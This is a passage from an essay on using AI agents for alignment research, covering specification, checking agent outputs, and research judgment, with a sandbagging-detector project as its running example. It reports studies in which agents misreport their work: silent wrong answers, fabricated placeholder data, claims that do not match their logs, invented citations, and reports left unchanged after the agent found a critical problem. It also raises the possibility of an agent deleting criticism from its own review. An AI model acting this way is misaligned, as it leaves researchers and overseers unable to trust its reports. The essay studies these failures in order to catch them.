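Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines specification more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 from users in many occupations. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A Claude model rated each person's expertise at the task, partly by how precisely they gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. Under this definition, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they state exactly which rules a Python script must enforce.

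Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people at intermediate level and above. The sessions compared involved the same kind of work, had similar estimated value and took place in the same month, so the gap isn't just due to experts choosing easier jobs. However, verified success required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, and someone who asks for tests will leave more of it. A looser measure, at least partial success, is less affected by this problem and shows a smaller gap, with 77% for novices and 91–92% for the others. Intermediate users and experts differed little on either measure. A working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to direct an agent on most everyday tasks, although few of those tasks would have been research at the edge of a field.

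### Whether better models will make the skill unnecessary

Specification may well be a temporary skill. A competent human research assistant wouldn't need the whole table above. They would know to test a detector on honest models, and they would ask about the budget. Models have read far more papers than any human assistant, so as they improve, they should infer what the researcher meant and ask about the rest.

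Models can already be trained to ask for clarification. The agent trained to do this in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions on one benchmark, and judged correctly whether to ask about 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions together. Asking good questions is harder. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle ambiguous requests, penalises redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question is worth more than ten vague ones.

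But a question can only draw out what the researcher knows, or prompt them to think about something they had missed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, looked at what happens when the person giving the instruction doesn't know everything the task requires. In their running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks an agent to add a module that retries payments. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a module that simply retried them all would charge customers twice. The user can't warn the agent because they haven't noticed the problem.

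Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks, 40 in software and 24 in research, each with five requirements. In one condition, the agent receives all five in writing. In the other, a simulated user gives it an instruction that covers at most two, and it has to work out the rest from the project's files and records or by running experiments. With the full specification, eight strong models met every requirement in 61–83% of tasks. With the partial instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64% to 11%. Writing a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it.

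The loss was greater on research tasks, where models given the partial instruction met only 30–66% as many requirements as they did with the full one, compared with 56–81% on software tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that a missed software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs the program, whereas a missed research requirement often concerns a control, a range of values or a budget, and doesn't cause a crash. The noise experiment with no honest models has this problem because it runs without errors.

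This is strong evidence that current agents don't reliably fill in a poor specification, but it doesn't measure how much a typical researcher loses, because Liu and colleagues deliberately left most of the requirements out of their instructions. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. They found that a general instruction helped a lot. Models told to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first attempt than models told to follow it literally. Developers can presumably train this habit into future models, and Liu and colleagues suggest using their method for producing such tasks to do it.

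A study of 100 real coding sessions gives a rough idea of how many missing requirements an agent could infer. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, a perfect agent could have inferred 52% from the project. Most of the others presumably depended on what the user wanted, or on facts that weren't in the project.

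In the sandbagging specification, too, an agent that has read the literature could fill in the honest models, the repeated random draws and the log, since these are standard practice. It can't work out from the literature whether a false alarm is worse than a miss, because that depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants to catch every suspicious model before release may accept several false alarms. A researcher who plans to publish a claim that a company's model is deceptive should accept hardly any. The essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* similarly argues that AI compresses the middle part of knowledge work, which is carrying out the task, but that deciding what to do is hard to automate.

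Anthropic suggests that if experts' advantage over novices shrinks as models improve, the models are probably starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. Experts still had a clear advantage in Anthropic's data, which end in April 2026.

So remembering standard practice will probably matter less, while deciding what would change one's mind should remain useful for longer. Agents will increasingly draft the specification and the researcher will correct it, which may be harder than it sounds. If an agent's draft has seven sensible lines but doesn't mention honest models, the researcher has to notice the omission.

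## Checking code, analyses and literature summaries written by models

A good specification makes it possible to judge an agent's result, but somebody still has to check the result against it. Software companies rely heavily on automated tests, which run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. Researchers can use tests too, but a test only catches mistakes that somebody thought of, and an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

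Suppose the agent in the sandbagging project writes a scoring script that takes the first A, B, C or D in a reply as the model's answer. It tests the script on the replies "B", "(C)" and "D.", and all the tests pass. But one of the honest models starts every reply with "Answer:", so the script always records the A in "Answer". If a quarter of the correct answers are A, this model scores about 25%, the same as guessing, and the researcher concludes that the model is hiding its ability.

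When data-analysis agents fail, they often don't report it. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examines 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (70%), the agent gave a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any failure. The lack of a reported failure is therefore poor evidence that an agent succeeded, although the 70% covers only failed runs and doesn't measure how often the agent was wrong overall.

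### Silent errors

Leaked test data makes a method look better than it is. An agent might train a sandbagging detector on replies from sixteen models and test it on other replies from the same sixteen. The detector can then do well by recognising each model's style, and it will fail on a seventeenth model. Test results can also leak into a system's choice of what to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out whole research projects. Neither trained on test data. But when the researchers altered the records so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score, one of the systems, AI Scientist-v2, picked that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0% before the change.

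A weakened baseline has much the same effect. The agent might compare noise injection with telling the model to do its best, but cut replies off after ten words in the second case. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 800 runs of research agents, including one on forecasting heating and cooling loads. The agent in that run noticed that its baseline was broken, but didn't make the one-line fix and opened its abstract with the wrong claim.

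Agents sometimes substitute placeholder data when the real data fail to load. For example, if a file of biology questions is missing, an agent may make up ten questions so the rest of the program can run, then report the score on those. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, documents several cases where agents filled the output files with hard-coded values or fitted curves after their simulations crashed or ran too slowly. The files had the right format, so the substitution was hard to spot from the files alone.

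A program raises an exception when something goes wrong, and code can catch the exception and carry on. This is sensible if the code tries again after a network timeout. But if it swallows the exception and records an empty reply, the scoring script marks the reply wrong, and the model with the slowest server appears to be sandbagging. The code review criteria in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, include handling expected failures and not swallowing unexpected ones.

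A metric can measure something other than what the researcher meant. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reports total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer. In the sandbagging project, a script that counts refusals as wrong answers would partly measure how cautious a model is about dangerous biology. Ability tests have the same problem when models cheat, because a model that finds the hidden answers gets the same score as one that solves the task. METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended so heavily on how it scored cheating attempts that it considered none of the figures robust.

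Reporting only the best run, as with the twenty noise strengths, can make a chance result look like a real effect. If a method does nothing and each test has a 5% chance of looking successful, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success.

The write-up may also claim more than the logs show. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 135 papers that nine agents wrote for a benchmark of open problems, mostly in physics, chemistry and scientific machine learning. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. It found mismatches between paper and code in 52% of its checks for them, but hard-coded values in only 1% of its checks for those. Most of these agents seem to have described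 roughly what they did without going back to check.

Agents differ widely in how often the results they report fail to match their own files. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected 117 agent-written computer science papers along with their code and logs. Reported results did not match the underlying files in 5% of the papers from Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% from Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% from Kimi Code. Fei and colleagues, however, found unsupported claims at nearly the same rate in all eight systems they tested, and doubt that stronger models will get rid of them.

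GPT-6 Astra's results are some evidence against this. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed, 11 of the model's 15 papers passed on integrity, while six of the nine agents had no passes. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason for suspicion. But a judge built on Claude Opus 5.5 also rated the papers from OpenAI's models cleanest, and so did a simple program that uses no language model. Newer agents probably make fewer of these errors, although none of these studies measured how often the errors occur in alignment research.

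### Checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive

Reading raw outputs takes little effort. The researcher reads each model reply next to the "correct" or "incorrect" label the script gave it. Anyone who did this would notice the "Answer:" mistake within minutes.

The number of replies to read depends on how rare an error the researcher wants to catch. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen labels are all right is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 59 labels, where it is 0.0485, so a random sample needs at least 59 labels to have a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

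This assumes that the reader recognises every error they see. If they notice only half, the chance of catching one falls to 78%, and they would need to read 119 replies to restore it to 95%. Finding no errors in a sample of 59 makes an error rate above 5% unlikely, but some labels may still be wrong.

Rarer errors can still ruin the experiment if they're concentrated in one place. Suppose 16 models answer 500 questions each, and the script mislabels a fifth of one honest model's replies but gets everything else right. That could easily make the model look like it was sandbagging, but only 1.25% of the 8,000 labels are wrong, so a random sample of 59 would contain none of the errors almost half the time. Reading 14 random replies from each model gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. That is 224 replies, or about an hour's work at 15 seconds each.

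The next check is to run a case with a known answer. The researcher can write ten replies by hand, work out the score, and see whether the script agrees. They can also run the whole experiment on a password-locked model with and without its password, since they know which score should be higher. Luo and colleagues used this kind of check on AI Scientist-v2. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set, so that no legitimate method could be expected to score above about 80% or 70%. In four of twenty runs, the system reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had often replaced the data with an easier set of its own or used only part of them, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. AI Scientist-v2 is now old, but the same check works on any agent.

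Shuffling the labels, here "sandbagger" and "honest", is a good way to find leaks. The researcher assigns them to the sixteen models at random, retrains the detector, and repeats this several times. There is no longer anything real to learn, so accuracy should average about 50%. If it stays at 80%, the detector is probably recognising individual models that appear in both the training and the test data. The researcher has to shuffle whole models, because shuffling reply by reply would give replies from the same model different labels and hide the leak. If all the sandbaggers had extra training and the honest models had none, the detector may have learned to spot the extra training, and this check would not catch it.

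Reimplementing the key metric takes longer. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's code writes their own short program to turn the raw replies into scores, then compares the two sets of scores reply by reply. Comparing only the totals can miss errors that cancel out. A person who can't program could ask another agent to do this, though it's disputed whether people can check code well without experience writing it themselves.

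Rerunning the experiment with new seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) takes computing time, but it can show whether a result was luck. If noise raised a model's score by 6 points with the first seed but changed it by between −2 and 2 points with the next five, the original result was probably luck. New seeds won't expose a bug, since it will be there in every run. Having the agent redo the whole task can also repeat a mistake. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compares the incorrect fixes that coding agents wrote in repeated attempts at the same problem and finds them nearly identical, because the agent misread the problem in the same way each time.

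Tracing every reported number to a log takes the most human effort. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked averaged 147 numerical claims each, not counting whole numbers. At three minutes per claim, checking one paper would take more than seven hours.

Searching the agent's files for each number would miss most of the errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled a sample of claims by hand and found 53 that the proper source didn't support. In 47 of the 53, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims, they estimated this share at 81%. In one paper, the score reported for the new method belonged to the baseline. Another paper gave 1.57 as the computational overhead, but the only matching figure in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

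Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does part of this work. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around the same number in the results files. It then repeats the search with slightly different numbers and approves the original only if it matches better than all the decoys. Of the 85 claims it approved in the labelled sample, 78 were traceable. But it approved only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a researcher would still have to check many claims by hand. Researchers can reduce this work by requiring the agent to generate every table directly from the results files, although the agent could still read the wrong file.

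### Checking a literature search

An agent's literature summary can cite a paper that doesn't exist, misdescribe one that does, or leave out the most important one. Invented references are the easiest to catch because anyone can look up a title, but they still get past reviewers at the conferences where alignment researchers publish. The AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, and three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such citations, though its staff checked each one by hand.

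Invented references are rare, at about 1% of papers, but they are becoming more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports them in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers at the most recent conference. Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical research and found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The rate is much higher in papers that agents write by themselves. Zhang and colleagues found invented references in 8% of papers from Codex, 36% from Claude Code and 72% from Kimi Code.

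Misdescriptions of papers take longer to catch because somebody has to open the paper. A summary might cite *Below-Chance Blindness*, which tested only small models, for the claim that language models never score below chance. Fei and colleagues found that 19% of agent runs contained citations that didn't support the sentence citing them. Researchers can check faster by having the agent quote the passage behind each claim. They then only have to confirm that the quote is in the paper and supports the claim, which usually takes a minute or two.

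Missing papers are the hardest of these problems to notice, and Fei and colleagues found thin literature searches in 55% of runs. A researcher who already knows five relevant papers can leave them out of the instructions and see how many the agent finds. The researcher can also run two separate searches and compare the results. If one finds 20 relevant papers, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The searches found 25 different papers, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because the estimate assumes the searches are independent, and two agents using the same search engine tend to miss the same obscure papers.

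### Review as the limit

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. If tracing the numbers in one paper takes seven hours, a researcher whose agents draft five papers a week would spend the whole working week checking them. The best evidence of how organisations respond comes from commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) as in early 2025.

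The company's number of pull requests more than tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

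He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes didn't lead to noticeably more bug fixes soon afterwards. This is mildly reassuring, and perhaps many of the lost reviews weren't catching much. But He and colleagues call these measures coarse, and the measures only capture problems that somebody notices. When a scoring script gives a false result, nobody may notice and fix it. The study also covers a single company, which was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it.

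Evidence from open-source AI projects is closer to alignment research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people running many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

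### Using a second model as the checker

Human reviewers are scarce, so the natural solution is to have another model do the checking. This works much better when the model is given the code and logs. Luo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for four kinds of methodological flaw in AI-generated projects, half of which had the flaw in question. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

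Even the better auditor would raise a lot of false alarms. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 projects out of 100 had a flaw, it would flag about 8 of the flawed projects and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so a person would have to review about 35 projects to find 8 flawed ones. That may still be worthwhile, since it saves reading the other 65.

Newer models do better, but they remain weak at catching numbers taken from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human labellers. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims but accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while their simple program accepted 7. Among the claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both the program and the model approved were traceable, so it makes sense to use both. The choice of judge also affects the verdict on a whole paper.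 On a sample of 30 papers, the judge built on Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge passed 6.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones, which matches the paper's figure. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. A checker from a different developer should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer share more errors. But it also finds that more accurate models share more errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

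Shared errors do the most damage when the obvious reading of a task is wrong. *Confident and Wrong* lists seven coding tasks on which at least three of four models failed silently. On tasks like these, agreement between models would be no evidence that the code is right. On another 16 tasks only one model failed silently, so a second model might well have caught the error. The sandbagging project could contain both kinds of error. A second model would probably notice the problem with the A in "Answer:". But if the specification doesn't cover refusals, both models may count them as wrong answers and agree on a misleading score.

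Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For code, a researcher could make twenty copies of the scoring script, plant a different silent error in each of ten, and ask the reviewing model which copies are sound. If it finds nine of the ten errors and wrongly flags one clean copy, it is probably worth using. If it misses every error involving refusals, the researcher knows to check those by hand. The planted errors should resemble mistakes that agents really make, because a model that finds crude bugs may still miss subtle ones.

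Someone also has to act on what the checker finds. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a critical problem in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. They suggest that the surrounding software reject a report until the agent has fixed the problem or changed the claim. An agent might respond by deleting the criticism from its self-review, so it would be safer to have a separate model write the review and to store it where the first agent can't edit it.

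## What research judgment is and how far models have it

A researcher can verify that an agent's result is correct without knowing whether the experiment was worth running. A sandbagging detector could pass every check on sixteen password-locked models and still be useless, because real sandbagging may look nothing like password-locking. Foreseeing this problem takes research judgment. People disagree about how much of it AI systems have, partly because they use the term for several different skills.

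### The parts of research judgment

Someone watching the sandbagging project could observe five parts of research judgment separately. The first is choosing a problem, such as detection rather than elicitation, and the observer can later see whether anyone used the answer. The second is designing a decisive experiment, one whose possible results point to different conclusions, and the observer can check this in advance by asking what each hypothesis predicts. The third is thinking of rival explanations, which the observer can measure by counting how many of a reviewer's objections the researcher had already written down. The fourth is weighing the evidence, which the observer can assess by comparing the researcher's confidence with the result of a replication. The fifth is deciding when to abandon a line of work, and the project log shows how long the researcher carried on after the results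 turned bad.

People can be good at some of these and bad at others. One researcher may design good experiments on unimportant questions, while another picks important questions but gives up on each after a week of poor results.

Neel Nanda uses "research taste" to mean the intuitions and judgment that guide any open-ended decision in a project. He thinks talent matters but that people mostly learn taste, slowly, because the feedback is poor. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a script runs, and an experiment usually gives results within hours or days, but it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good. Someone who picks two problems a year has only ten results to learn from after five years. Those results are also hard to interpret, since a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution.

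Once a person has research taste, using it takes little time. Nanda meets each pair of researchers he supervises through MATS for an hour and a half a week, and he describes his main role as lending them his taste. He helps them choose a problem, think of other explanations for a result, and decide when to give up on a dead end. A supervisor can save a month of work by taking ten seconds to ask, "Have you tried just telling the model to do its best?" Nanda also warns that people tend to become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are good.

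His account is based on his experience supervising about 50 junior researchers, not on measurement. But it suggests that AI systems should do well when a computer can score an idea in half an hour, because an agent can then get more feedback in a week than a person gets in a career. Agents are as short of feedback as people are when nobody can score the idea.

### Two experiments of equal cost

Suppose the new model scores 40% on the biology test and the researcher expected about 60%. The hypothesis is that the model is sandbagging. The main rival explanation is that it answers honestly but in a format the scoring script misreads. The researcher has one afternoon and $50 of GPU time, enough for one experiment. They could train the model briefly on correct worked examples and test it again. Or they could rescore it without further training, using the probability it assigns to each of the letters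 A to D, so that the format of its written answers no longer matters.

Rescoring is a more informative test than training, even though training sounds more thorough. Training should raise the score whether the model is sandbagging or the problem is formatting, because the examples would also teach an honest model the expected format. Suppose a rise is 90% likely if the model is sandbagging and 80% likely if the problem is formatting. A researcher who starts at even odds and then sees a rise should be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, confident that the model is sandbagging, so they have learned almost nothing. For rescoring, suppose instead that the score is 90% likely to stay low if the model is sandbagging and 10% likely if the problem is formatting. A score that stays low should then raise the researcher's confidence to 90%, and one that jumps should lower it to 10%.

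This calculation is routine, but it takes judgment to think of the formatting problem and consider it the most likely alternative to sandbagging. If the most likely alternative were that the model doesn't know much biology, training would be the better experiment, because a few worked examples could bring out a sandbagging model's ability but would hardly help a model that lacks the knowledge. Rescoring would leave both with low scores. The same experiment can therefore be decisive or worthless depending on which alternative deserves attention, even though it runs without errors and produces a tidy plot either way.

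*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) measured something close to this. Six models each read recent language-processing papers and proposed small follow-up experiments, which separate agents ran. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, proposed sound experiments as often as GPT-6.1 Sol did. But the results gave evidence about the hypothesis in only 38% of Luna's sound experiments, compared with 74% of Sol's, so the larger model seems much better at designing informative experiments. Three AI reviewers, one of them GPT-6.1 Sol, made these judgments. No human researchers proposed experiments, so it's unclear how often people propose sound experiments that turn out to be uninformative.

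### Two questions without a score

In what Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations, the two agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and had to make most of these judgments themselves. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can break a model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agents received background on each problem but no hints about which approach might work.

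The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent appeared to have hand-picked the traits, hadn't justified its small training sets, and used a possibly circular measure of success. It also found that changing the weights worked no better than a rival method with the same training budget, which left little reason to care about its approach. The other agent wrongly ruled out every signal inside the model, then proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

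The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents rejected most of those hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, often hand-picked or artificial. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never resumed the search, although it had more than 100 hours left.

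The agents were too slow to abandon their papers, however. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but they kept adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The AI reviews raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, along with minor ones. The agents couldn't tell which criticisms were fatal and gave them all similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewer may not have good judgment either, because it might have rejected any paper.

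This evidence comes from only two papers, both rejected, and five runs, two of which were pilots with the model's reasoning turned off. It shows that capable agents can fail in this way, but not how often they do. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that nothing had worked, which may have pushed them towards inflated negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or logic, or just got stuck on their first ideas.

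### Ten alignment failures with a score

Chen and colleagues got far better results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their agents reduced all ten alignment failures they worked on and beat the best human ideas on seven of them.

People had decided much of the setup beforehand. They defined each failure as a specific behaviour. Sycophancy, for instance, meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. They also chose the small models to be fixed and three to five benchmarks for each failure, and limited training to about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour, and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

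People also wrote the formula for the score. For each benchmark, it calculates the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the new method closes. A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The formula then combines these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, its total score is zero, so an agent can't get a high score by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

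Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results and submitting one method after another. The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents weren't just learning to pass the tests. But when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. So the people who chose several different benchmarks had done an important part of the research before the agents started.

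The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. A researcher with even one trial run would probably have caught some of those problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

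They also compared 30 runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's starting idea added nothing measurable. This doesn't mean that the agents were inventive, since 98% of their methods on sycophancy built on a well-known earlier approach by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. That was enough because the agents had a reliable score and hundreds of attempts.

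The score can also come from an AI auditor that holds open-ended conversations with the model, instead of from fixed benchmarks. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 used such scores to try to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls the study's results "early positive signals" and notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic's blog calls the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the agents' achievement more accurately.

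### What happens when the score disappears

Bad judgment wastes much less time when a problem has a score. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a poor idea, lose half an hour, and see from the leaderboard that it was poor. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as controlling a persona, and whether a failed test meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too small. If 150 agents had worked on that question, someone would have had to read 150 papers. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment also fits this explanation, since its agents beat human researchers on a problem with a fixed score, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

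But the studies by Kirgis and Chen also differ in difficulty, since it's harder to write a paper for a leading conference than to beat an idea someone developed in eight hours. Finding out how much the score matters would require testing the same task with and without it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this as part of a larger test of experimental judgment. In eight tasks from AI development, including one on making models resist adversarial prompts, the model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent ran them, so weak programming couldn't hide good judgment. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best expert. If the expert took 20 GPU hours to reach a result and the model took 10, the model would have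 a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So when the problem and the score are fixed, a current model can design experiments more efficiently than good human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts still had access to the score, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with experts without it.

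This supports the idea that models depend on a score, but the loss was smaller than the two rejected papers might suggest. Opus 5.0 often compensated by building its own test from public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. It also had information that alignment researchers often lack, namely that a hidden score existed and that somebody had chosen a sensible problem. For example, no such score exists for whether a company's new model is deceptive.

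Some of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues described also appeared on tasks with a score. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored smaller improvements. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through. These habits may be easy to change. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and listed conditions for stopping a run early. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the confidence interval includes zero gain.

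None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new method. None of the human submissions did either, so these tasks can't show whether people are more inventive than models.

### Choosing what to study

*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of problem, which is the part of research judgment with the slowest feedback. The most relevant evidence for alignment research comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which models chose the better of two AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had already rated. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

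The researchers didn't agree much at first either. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs, and 68% afterwards among those who felt strongly confident. It reached 77% only for pairs of proposals whose ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Some of the early disagreement came from people misreading a proposal, and some from different views on which techniques would work. A researcher's taste in problems is probably part skill and part personal opinion, so a model that doesn't match it doesn't necessarily lack skill.

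*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers later published, rather than asking experts for their opinions. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025. The models reached only about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that the same research communities published in 2026. They often identified the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete plan. This is a questionable measure of judgment, though, because research communities follow fashions. A model that proposed an excellent experiment nobody else had thought of would get no credit.

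Models also seem better at producing good ideas than at picking them out. Kanke asked each agent to rank its own five experiments before anyone ran them. The AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they did better than taking the experiment each agent had written first. One reason may be that models approve of too many ideas, which leaves them little basis for choosing among their own. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge the soundness of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, and Kanke cites its finding that models lean strongly towards approval.

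Agents that choose their own questions may also prefer safe ones. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers gave five agent-written papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they considered the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviewers are weak judges of novelty, but we would also expect a predictable answer from an experiment that can't separate a hypothesis from its rival.

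In alignment research, plausible but misguided work could be worse than no work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that even agents with no intention of sabotaging research could produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that nobody notices. The developers would then wrongly believe that their system was aligned. The two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were so poor that experts confidently rejected them. But a better agent might write a persuasive paper based on the training experiment in the sandbagging project, and a busy reader might never think of the formatting problem.

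### Whether "taste" just means what models can't do yet

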